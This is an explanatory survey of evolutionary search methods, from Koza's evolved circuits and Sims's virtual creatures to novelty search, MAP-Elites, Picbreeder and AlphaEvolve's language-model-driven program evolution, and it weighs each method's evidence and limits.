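One target was a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the random starting population had a single capacitor that drained some of the signal to ground. It was a poor filter, but selection could improve on it. The final circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with one capacitor and one inductor, and it infringed a patent that George Campbell received in 1917.

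By 2010 Koza had counted 76 results from genetic programming that he considered competitive with human work. Of these, 31 involved patents: most either infringed an earlier patent or did the same job in another way, and two were patentable new inventions. For six patented analog circuits and six patented lens systems, the search produced one design in each group that infringed the patent. In the other ten cases, its design either used the patent's underlying idea in a structure the patent didn't cover or didn't resemble the inventor's. Koza's explanation is that a specification usually has many solutions and the search isn't biased toward the one a person happened to patent.

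In *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues report that all 11 runs on the six circuits gave a satisfactory design, not counting partial runs for debugging. That is a high success rate for a method that depends so much on chance. But people had patented these circuits in 2000 or later, so they had already done part of the inventing by choosing the problems and showing that each was solvable and worth solving.

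The two new inventions are therefore better evidence. Both concern controllers, the devices that hold a machine at a set speed, temperature or position. One is a set of improved rules for tuning the standard type, called PID. The other is a group of non-PID controllers that outperformed PID controllers tuned by two well-known sets of rules. Koza and two colleagues received a US patent covering this work in 2005. The run behind the patent application took 28.8 days on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II computers, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ processor cycles by the group's own figures.

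### Virtual creatures

Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, evolved bodies together with the neural circuits that controlled them. Each creature's genotype was a directed graph in which each node described a block-shaped body part and each connection specified where to attach another part. A connection from a node back to itself made a chain of similar segments, and two connections to one node made a pair of matching limbs. The nodes contained small networks of artificial neurons that read sensors and drove the joints, so a copied limb came with a copy of its controller.

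Sims used separate fitness functions for swimming, walking, jumping and following a target. For swimming, he turned off gravity, simulated water resistance and rewarded speed. With a population of 300, a run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. Some creatures swam with paddles and others wriggled like snakes. Sims thought some of the ways of moving would be difficult to invent or build by design.

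Nobody built Sims's creatures, and he measured their success only in his simulator. He expected them to exploit its bugs. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*, describe several groups, including their own, that reproduced his results with other software on ordinary PCs and in some cases extended them.

### Bodies made from frog cells

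Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, used designs from a simulator to build organisms from living tissue. These are called xenobots, after the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Each simulated candidate was a small three-dimensional arrangement of soft blocks, some passive, like skin, and others contracting rhythmically, like heart muscle. For the walking task, fitness was the distance the body travelled in a fixed time. The team ran the search 100 times from different random starting designs.

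Before building anything, the researchers discarded designs that stopped working when they randomly varied the timing of the contractions, and designs whose shapes they couldn't make. They then took cells from early frog embryos, let them clump together, and carved the clumps under a microscope to match the chosen design. The finished bodies were less than a millimetre across and crawled along the bottom of a dish.

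Any lump of beating muscle might drift, so the team also tested a design upside down. It travelled much less far in both the simulation and the dish, which is evidence that the shape and the placement of the muscle produced the movement. The simulation matched the general behaviour in the dish but not every detail, and people still had to carry out some of the steps between the computer and the dish.

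### When is a result "human-competitive"?

The Humies are annual prizes for evolutionary results that compete with human work. The organisers replaced their eight criteria with four in 2026. A result has to meet at least one, and its significance must be clear at arm's length, without relying on the opinion of its authors, their institution or their close associates. The ST5 team entered its first antenna in 2004 under the old rules. It does less well under the new ones:

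| Criterion since 2026 | The ST5 antenna |
|---|---|
| A. It would qualify today as a patentable new invention. | Possible, but the 2004 entry did not claim this. |
| B. A peer-reviewed scientific journal published it as a new scientific result, independent of its evolutionary origin. | Doubtful. The later journal articles present the antenna as an example of evolutionary design. |
| C. It is better than the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty. | Arguable. It had a human rival, but one mission's antenna specification is hardly a long-standing problem. |
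| D. It wins a regulated competition involving people or programs they wrote. | No. The contractor won a competition for the job, in which the evolved antenna took no part. |

Criterion C depends on whether the antenna was better than the contractor's, and the team's accounts differ. In their entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden stated that the contractor's antenna failed the mission requirements and theirs met them. According to the 2003 paper, the mission managers had also listed "desired" gains at low angles and were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to those. The contractor designed for the desired gains, and its antenna satisfied the managers even though it did not meet the strict requirements. The 2008 article calls the evolved and conventional antennas "comparable in performance", but *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby,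 Lohn and Linden, 2011) reports that both first-round evolved antennas outperformed the contractor's.

NASA's decision to fly the later antenna is strong evidence that it worked. The decision is weaker as an independent judgment, because much of the team worked at a NASA centre and two of the 2003 paper's co-authors worked at the centre that tested the antenna.

The new rules also change which results on Koza's list qualify. The old criterion A accepted any previously patented result, so a circuit that reproduced Campbell's 1917 filter counted. That circuit would not count under the new version, but the controllers still would, since the patent office judged them new.

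### Cost, realism and manufacture

In all four cases, the search had to simulate every candidate, and simulation usually takes up most of the computing time. According to *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, Sims put the share at more than 95% for his creatures. A commercial circuit needs several simulations per candidate because it has to work at different temperatures, supply voltages and component speeds. Testing every combination of two temperatures, two voltages and three component speeds takes 12 simulations.

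One remedy is to train a neural network on the results of earlier simulations and use it to estimate the scores, which takes a small fraction of the time. The search may then favour designs that the network scores too highly, so engineers have to check the top-scoring designs in the full simulator and eventually in physical tests.

Full simulators also simplify. The ST5 spacecraft was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, too large to simulate for every candidate antenna, so the program treated its top surface as an infinite metal sheet. The team then reanalysed the best designs with a surface of the right shape and size. Adrian Thompson avoided these simplifications by evolving a circuit on a real chip.

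A design can also work in a realistic simulation and still be useless to a manufacturer. Koza and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier runs didn't reject circuits that drew enormous currents. Those runs also let component values range over ten orders of magnitude, while practical circuits need values within about three. Their next project, a commercial amplifier, had 16 performance measures to combine into one score. If low distortion and low bias (an unwanted constant voltage in the output) count as much as amplification, a plain wire scores very well even though it doesn't amplify, because it adds neither distortion nor bias. Almost any single change to the wire lowers the score, so the search gets stuck there.

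### Would another method have done as well?

None of the four cases rules this out. Lohn and colleagues say they did not try to compare their algorithms with other search techniques or collect statistics over repeated runs, because they were aiming for an antenna that met the requirements. For a later satellite, TDRS-C, the same group found its best antenna by combining a genetic algorithm with a hill climber. A simple hill climber beat the genetic algorithm on the Royal Road function R1, and restarting one from many random designs might work for an antenna arm with only 12 numbers to set.

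Gradient-based methods are another alternative to evolutionary search. If the simulator can calculate how the score responds to a small change in each dimension, an optimiser can adjust all the dimensions at once. The adjoint method does this calculation with about as much computation as one extra simulation, even for a design with thousands of dimensions. An evolutionary search gets only a score from each simulation, so it has to compare many candidates to estimate which changes help. A neural network that replaces the simulator usually provides gradients as well, so it helps both kinds of search.

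Gradient methods find the nearest local optimum, which may be a poor design overall. Lohn and colleagues make a similar point about the local optimisation tools antenna designers already used, which need a first guess close to the final design. Gradients are also of little direct use for adding a transistor or changing a connection, because neither can be done in small steps. Koza's circuits are therefore a better case for evolutionary search than the antenna, at least for choosing components and connections. Once those are fixed, a gradient method could tune the component values.

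## What happens when search rewards difference instead of success?

Every search described so far chooses parents by their scores, and on a deceptive problem the wrong candidates score best. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the score and breeds from the candidates that behave least like anything the search has already produced. On some problems it finds solutions that the same algorithm almost never finds when it selects by score. Stanley and others have argued more generally from results like these that a search for something ambitious may do better without a goal.

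### How novelty search scores a candidate

Novelty search keeps the usual evolutionary loop and replaces only the fitness function. Someone first chooses a behaviour descriptor, the few measured features by which the program compares two candidates. For a robot in a maze, this could be the point where the robot ends up when time runs out. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define the novelty of a candidate x as

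ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is closest to that of x. These neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Run every candidate and record its descriptor.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours and average the distances to them.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if the average exceeds a set threshold.
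4. Breed from the candidates with the highest averages.
5. Stop if any candidate has reached the goal. The goal has no other role in selection.

Suppose the archive holds the end points (0,0), (1,0) and (5,5), with k = 2, ignoring the current population. A robot that ends at (4,4) is 1.41 from (5,5) and 5 from (1,0), so it scores about 3.21. A robot that ends at (1,1) is 1 from (1,0) and 1.41 from (0,0), so it scores about 1.21. The first robot is more likely to become a parent, regardless of where the exit is.

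If that robot joins the archive, a later one that also ends at (4,4) scores (0 + 1.41)/2, or 0.71. The archive therefore discourages the population from returning to areas it has already explored. In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley used squared distances, which give the two robots scores of 13.5 and 1.5 and so favour remote end points even more.

### Mazes and walking robots

A neural network steered each simulated robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. They tested three ways of selecting parents: by novelty, by how close the robot finished to the exit, and at random. They ran each method 40 times on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

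| Parents selected by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of end point | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and the objective-based search needed 56,334. The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the exit, and a robot has to move much further from the exit before it can reach it. Rewarding closeness there did no better than choosing parents at random. (A later passage of the paper gives 4 successes for it instead of 3, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

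The second task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance-rewarding search walked 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the distance-rewarding runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Early in the search, a robot that lunges and falls forward scores well, while one that has begun to swing its legs rhythmically may fall sooner and score worse.

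This comparison is less even than the one in the maze because the two searches used different information. The novelty descriptor recorded the robot's position every second, whereas the fitness function used only the distance between start and finish. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding the extra information to the fitness function would have favoured a particular style of walking.

Lehman and Stanley explain the successes by arguing that a task limits how many different things a robot can do. Once the archive contains several ways of falling over, a robot that stays upright is new. In the maze, the walls impose this limit, because reaching a new place eventually requires getting round them. To test this, they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could also wander off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the objective-based search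 in 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search has no reason to improve a behaviour after finding it. A robot that barely staggers to a new place scores the same as one that walks there efficiently. Quality diversity methods look for many different candidates, each as good as possible of its kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

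1. Choose a fitness function and a few features, and divide the range of each feature into intervals. Together the intervals form a grid.
2. Generate some random candidates and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the fittest.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make an offspring from its occupant by mutation, crossover or both.
4. Measure the offspring's fitness and features.
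5. Store the offspring if its cell is empty or if it is fitter than the occupant, which it replaces. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the computing budget runs out.

The grid is both the population and the archive. As an example, take robots with height and weight as the features and speed as the fitness, and divide each feature into three intervals. Five candidates arrive in this order:

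| Candidate | Cell | Speed | Result | Filled cells | Sum of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | short, light | 4 | stored | 1 | 4 |
| B | tall, heavy | 2 | stored | 2 | 6 |
| C | short, light | 7 | replaces A | 2 | 9 |
| D | short, light | 6 | discarded | 2 | 9 |
| E | middle height, heavy | 3 | stored | 3 | 12 |

The finished grid looks like this:

| | Light | Middle weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
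| Short | C (7) | empty | empty |
| Middle height | empty | empty | E (3) |
| Tall | empty | empty | B (2) |

D is three times as fast as B, but B survives because the two never compete. An algorithm that kept the three fastest robots would have kept C, D and A, which are all short and light.

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the three usual measures of such a grid. Coverage is the fraction of cells filled, here 3/9 or 33%. The quality-diversity score is the sum of the fitnesses in the filled cells, here 12, and the maximum fitness is 7. Four robots with a speed of 3 in four different cells would also score 12, so the score has to be read together with the other two measures. Mouret and Clune's version of coverage counts only the cells that can be filled. If physics ruled out three of these nine combinations, coverage would be 3/6, or 50%.

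In their main test, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a target pattern. The grid's features were a network's total connection cost and how modular it was. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm or an extension of novelty search in which candidates compete with their neighbours. It also found the best single networks, although the ordinary algorithm selected only for performance. But that algorithm had no mechanism for preserving diversity, which made it a fairly weak comparison on a deceptive problem. Mouret and Clune labelled the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo its experiments.

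Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of some winning networks. Parents usually came from nearby cells, but the full lineages of four randomly chosen networks passed through many regions of the grid, so a network had often descended from others with quite different combinations of features. They also cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than a separate search devoted to that cell alone. Some systems that evolve program code with a language model now store their candidates in a similar grid.

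### Picbreeder

People can also do the selecting. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, chose the most appealing as parents, and got a new generation of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish their results for others to breed further. Each image came from a CPPN, the kind of pattern-generating network described in the previous section, and NEAT varied the networks. After seven years the site had almost 10,000 images from over 1,000 users, according to Stanley's slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

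Visitors sometimes had a target in mind, but the site as a whole had none. Visitors bred recognisable butterflies, cars, faces and a skull. The skull took 74 generations in all, and its ancestors included images resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six of these images again, using each as a target. They used the same software but replaced the human visitor with a fitness function that measured how closely an image matched the target, pixel by pixel and along its edges. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 images per run.

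| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

Picbreeder's visitors reached the skull through about 1,100 images, counting 15 for each generation in its lineage. Each automated run evaluated 4.5 million images without reproducing it. The encoding can't be the cause, since the same type of network had already produced the skull. The fitness function also worked in a simpler test. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network layout for the simple pattern and evolved only the connection weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

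### The stepping-stones argument

Woolley and Stanley concluded that the objective itself had caused the failures. They argue, as do Lehman and Stanley, that reaching something complicated requires intermediate forms, or stepping stones, which often look nothing like the final result. A fitness function that rewards resemblance to the goal discards these forms, and a better measure of resemblance would discard them more reliably. But a person who likes a doughnut shape for its own sake, or an algorithm that keeps it because it is new, will preserve it, and someone may later turn it into a skull. Since nobody can know beforehand which forms will prove useful, they argue, a search with an ambitious aim should collect interesting forms instead of selecting for that aim.

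The Picbreeder evidence supports the first half of this claim better than the second. The skull evolved through images unlike it, and the failed runs show that pixel-by-pixel resemblance is a poor guide along such a path. Woolley and Stanley did not test whether a search without a goal would find the skull a second time, and they consider it virtually impossible for even a person to breed it again from scratch. The runs may therefore have failed partly because any one particular image is hard to reach by any route. Woolley and Stanley more or less accept this, and reply that Picbreeder's achievement is its steady supply of interesting images, rather than any specific one.

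### Does the goal have to go?

Later searches reached Picbreeder images while still aiming for them. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, found that quality diversity far outperformed objective-based search at matching images that people had evolved. This supports the idea of stepping stones but counts against abandoning the goal, because the search kept a varied collection of images while still aiming at a target. Kumar and colleagues, including Clune and Stanley (2025), reproduced the skull exactly in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They used gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the error. The resulting network is organised very differently inside from the one people bred, but the experiment shows that a search aiming for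 the skull can find it.

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) pose a more direct challenge in *Objectives Are All You Need*. They split one objective into many and used lexicase selection to choose parents. For each parent, lexicase selection puts the objectives in a random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the objectives run out.

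One of their problems was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares without landing on any twice. Suppose one candidate visits 5 squares in each quarter of the board before breaking a rule, and another visits 12 in one quarter and 2 in each of the others. A search that uses the total selects the first candidate, 20 to 18. A search with a separate objective for each quarter selects the second whenever its best quarter is considered first. This search therefore preserves specialists without measuring how different they are.

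In ten runs of each method, lexicase selection with 16 or 64 objectives found longer tours than MAP-Elites. On a deceptive maze, every version with more than one objective reached the exit and beat MAP-Elites even on the quality-diversity score, which MAP-Elites is designed to raise. The single-objective version failed. Splitting the score by location gives the algorithm some information about where each robot went, much as a descriptor would, but splitting it by time, so that each stage of the journey counted separately, worked about as well on this maze. When the aim was to reach every part of the maze using little energy, the outcome depended more on how Boldi and colleagues divided the score.

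Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, point out that most earlier studies compared novelty search or quality diversity only with a search on a single objective. The case for dropping objectives had therefore rested mostly on easier comparisons. The results together suggest that keeping candidates that a single score would reject is what matters on a deceptive problem, and that removing the objective is one way to do this.

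Removing the goal isn't enough either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay of Picbreeder in which a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, replaced the human visitors for runs of 2,000 sessions with no target. Left to itself, the model often published dozens of minor variations on one form. On a measure of how much the images varied in appearance, its archives scored 0.614, almost the same as archives built by random choices (0.612) and well below the human archive (0.681).

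Telling the model to adopt one of 1,000 personalities in each session raised this to 0.665 and brought the variety of subjects, judged from automatic captions, up to the human level. But 10–20% of the images in archives made with many personalities were noisy grey patterns, which seem to receive a wide range of captions without depicting anything. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, published by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, adds that the agents often refined an existing idea when people would have dropped it for something unexpected. Picbreeder's success therefore seems to have depended a good deal on its visitors' judgement about which odd shapes to pursue.

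### Choosing what counts as different

An algorithm needs some substitute for that judgement, and in novelty search and MAP-Elites the substitute is the behaviour descriptor. Lehman and Stanley tried several on the enclosed hard maze:

- Recording the robot's position 200 times per run, which makes a descriptor of 400 numbers, caused no significant loss of performance.
- Dividing the maze into a four-by-four grid and recording only the final square made the search about three times slower, but it still found solutions.
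- Using the robot's final distance from the exit as the descriptor cut the success rate to 11 runs in 40.

The last descriptor fails because it treats every point on a circle around the exit as the same. A robot on the correct path may therefore not count as novel if another robot has already reached a dead end the same distance from the exit. The four-by-four grid is also crude, but it only groups places that are close together.

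The test with 400 numbers shows that a long descriptor isn't always a problem. Walls still confined the robots, and NEAT's small early networks produced simple behaviours first. The difficulty arises when there are endless ways to be different that lead to nothing useful, as in the maze with missing walls. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) describes novelty search in large behaviour spaces as increasingly unfocused, with most of the search spent in regions that never yield a promising candidate. Randomness makes this worse. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) mentions the "noisy TV" problem, in which a search counts noise as novelty. A screen of static shows a new picture every moment, so a search that rewards new pictures could keep rewarding the static forever.

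A more basic limit of MAP-Elites is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million, so users have to choose a handful of features without knowing whether they are the right ones. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies quality diversity to sounds, notes that choosing features by hand requires expertise and may miss important relationships. Features from a classifier trained on labelled examples can reflect biases in those examples.

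### Descriptors that a program learns

One solution is to let the program find its own features. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes how an earlier method, AURORA, does this. AURORA records data from each candidate's run and trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Those numbers become the candidate's descriptor. AURORA retrains the network as the archive grows. Retraining can stretch or shrink the space of descriptors, so AURORA also has to readjust how far apart two candidates must be to count as different.

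*Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) reports that methods like AURORA have trouble learning from data that the search is still producing. Its method starts with a batch of random candidates, learns a first set of descriptors from their behaviour, and updates the model at regular intervals during the search.

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) defines a controller's behaviour mathematically by its occupancy measure, which is roughly how often it visits each situation and what it does there. AutoQD estimates these measures from sample runs and turns each into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists approximates the difference between the two controllers' behaviour. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis proved that the approximation converges to the true distance as the number of samples and the length of the lists increase. AutoQD then keeps only the few directions in which behaviour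 varies most and passes them to a quality diversity algorithm. In several simulated control tasks, this produced diverse controllers without any features chosen by hand.

These methods still depend on human choices, including which data to record and how many numbers to keep. They also tend to treat the largest variation as the most important. In the maze without outer walls, the largest variation could easily be in where a robot wanders outside it. Some recent systems combine learned and handmade measures. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), a search through simulated ecosystems, uses a pretrained vision model to compare images of its worlds, but it uses handmade statistics to judge novelty against its archive, such as how much space each species occupies and how that changes over time.

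## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

Genetic programming keeps its candidates valid by swapping whole branches of program trees, but it picks the branches at random. A large language model is trained on a great deal of human-written code, so the programs it produces usually run and its changes often make sense. Language-model-driven evolution keeps the population, evaluator and selection of the older methods but replaces random mutation with a request to a model.

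### From single functions to whole programs

Researchers often call this approach "evolution through large models", after work by Joel Lehman, a co-inventor of novelty search, and his colleagues. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes it as replacing random bit-flipping with informed, language-based changes. In 2023 Google DeepMind applied it to open mathematical problems with its FunSearch system. One was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points you can choose in a grid with three positions per dimension without any three lying on a line (counting lines that wrap around the edges). FunSearch found new solutions by evolving one short function in an otherwise fixed program.

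DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, can change much more of the program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function, 10–20 lines at most | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
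| Model outputs needed | millions | thousands |
| Models | small, with no gain from larger ones | the better the model, the better the results |
| Prompt | earlier solutions only | also instructions, test results and background |
| Scores | one | several at once |

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, considers the basic idea behind FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to be the same. By his count, FunSearch succeeded on four mathematical problems and AlphaEvolve on thirteen. AlphaEvolve also succeeded on matrix multiplication and a handful of practical problems at Google.

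### AlphaEvolve's loop

The user supplies a starting program, with comments that mark which parts may change, and an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The starting program has to be complete, but it can be as crude as a few functions that return constants. Each pass through the loop then goes as follows:

1. Draw a parent program from the program database, along with a few other programs as "inspirations".
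2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions, and any equations or papers the user has provided.
3. Send the prompt to a language model, which replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent's code and gives a replacement.
4. Apply the edits to the parent to make a child program.
5. Run the child in the evaluator.
6. Store the child and its scores in the database, where it may later serve as a parent or an inspiration.

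The database borrows from two older methods, MAP-Elites and the island model. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate of each kind. The island model has several populations evolve mostly apart and occasionally exchange members, so that one early success can't take over all of them at once. The original version used two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer but better ones.

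Testing a candidate program can take on the order of 100 hours of computing, so users can arrange the tests from easiest to hardest. A program that does badly on the easy tests is not run on the ones that need more computing.

The inspirations serve the same purpose as crossover. Assumpção and colleagues, whose system is similar, point out that splicing two programs together would require finding compatible passages in both, which is very error-prone. A model with several programs in its prompt can instead add their ideas to the parent through ordinary edits, so a child can draw on any number of programs.

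### How a model's edits differ from random ones

Novikov and colleagues give an example in which the program being edited trains a neural network to classify images. The prompt contains an earlier version with an accuracy of 0.796 and the current one, with 0.862. The model's reply begins with a short rationale that the network is small and needs more capacity and some protection against overfitting. It then makes two edits in different parts of the file. One raises the number of blocks in the network from three to six, and the other switches to a variant of the training algorithm that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

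The second edit adds only 20 characters. Inserting 20 characters chosen at random from the 95 printable ones, even in the right places, would produce that edit about once in 4 × 10³⁹ attempts. This exaggerates how hard it is to find an improvement by chance, because many other edits would also help and genetic programming doesn't work letter by letter. But random changes to a program of this size are still far more likely to break it than to improve it.

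A model trained on human code is more likely to meet Altenberg's condition, that fitter parents have more of the best offspring, because its changes suit the kinds of programs people write. By the same reasoning, it should help less when the best solution is unlike anything in its training data.

A language model also tends to propose the same ideas repeatedly. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better when it occasionally used cheaper models than when it used only high-end ones. They suggest that the cheaper models, though generally worse, added variety.

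The other drawback is that a call to a language model takes vastly more computation than flipping a bit or adding an edge to a graph, so a conventional search can test thousands or even millions of times as many candidates. AlphaEvolve compensates by evolving programs that do the searching. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One call to the model can then produce a program that searches through millions of objects, using little computation for each. The final result often comes from a series of such programs, with early ones making large, rough gains and later ones fine-tuning.

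### Forty-eight multiplications

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If you treat a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks and use his method at both levels, you need 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but those can't be applied recursively to blocks within blocks.

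Recursion makes the saving worthwhile because it compounds at each level. A matrix with 4¹⁰ rows (about a million) has ten levels of 4×4 blocks, and (48/49)¹⁰ is about 0.81, so the new method uses about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods. It started from a standard gradient-based program that tries to write matrix multiplication as a sum of simple terms, each requiring one multiplication. The evaluator ran every version from several random starting points and scored it by the smallest number of terms it reached and the share of starts that reached that number. The second measure rewarded versions that reached the same number more reliably, so scores could improve even before a version got from 49 terms to 48. The evaluator also rounded every value to a whole or half number to make sure the method was exact.

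AlphaEvolve took 15 mutations to reach the successful program, which differed from the original in its training algorithm, starting values, error measure and the random noise it added at several stages. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known number of multiplications for 14 of the matrix sizes tested. For 3×3 matrices, it only matched the known 23.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

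### Use at Google and beyond

According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement accompanying the paper, the system wrote a short, readable scheduling rule that Google's data centres had used for over a year. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made that step 23% faster in Gemini and cut the model's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the step had taken about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, another routine that language models rely on, by as much as 32.5%. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and Google adopted the new circuit after checking that it still worked correctly.

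A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's chips. The system had also cut by 20% the amount of data that Spanner, a Google database, writes to storage for each request.

These figures come from Google and describe its own product. The company has deployed much of this code at large scale, which is good evidence that it runs properly. But neither announcement includes the number of failed attempts or an estimate of what engineers could have achieved with the same effort.

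Google Cloud now sells AlphaEvolve as a service. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview in December 2025, and the service became generally available on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the models, the program database and the component that builds prompts. Customers supply a starting program and an evaluator, which they can run on their own machines.

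Klarna, a payments company, reports that a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. The retailer Coolblue reports that 200 iterations cut the error of its demand forecasts by over 5%. Google selected these testimonials, so they are weak evidence of how a typical customer fares.

### Sixty-seven problems and a hint

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reported its failures as well as its successes. It matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it for several, and fell short on others. They think AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that were already within reach but that nobody had found the time to work out, and that it is probably the wrong tool when progress needs a deep new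 idea.

When the goal was a general recipe rather than a single record-breaking object, the evaluator scored each program on many sizes at once. This worked well for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, Deep Think (another Google system) proved a formula for its size, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form a computer could check.

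People had to help with the related Nikodym problem. It concerns a q×q grid whose coordinates come from a finite field, a number system with only q elements. A Nikodym set is a set of grid points such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. Mathematicians already knew how to build one with about q² − q^(3/2) points when q is a perfect square.

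Without hints, AlphaEvolve saved only on the order of q·log q points. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prompt that said a construction with about q² − q^(3/2) points was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that saved some fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several that matched the known size. For q = 10,201 (101²), q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and q·log q is about 94,000, so the hint led to a saving about eleven times as large, ignoring constant factors.

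The hint didn't include a method. It may have steered the model away from weaker constructions it would otherwise have kept refining, or it may have helped the model retrieve the published construction from its training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the researchers could give the hint only because someone had already found the answer.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better with advice from an expert in the problem than with advice from someone else. They usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but that may understate the work involved. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months revising their problem specifications as they discovered constraints they had left out.

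### How much does evolution contribute?

AlphaEvolve's results depend on a capable model, an evaluator, a well-posed problem and an evolutionary loop, so we can't tell from them how much the loop adds. The natural test is to simplify the loop and keep the other three the same.

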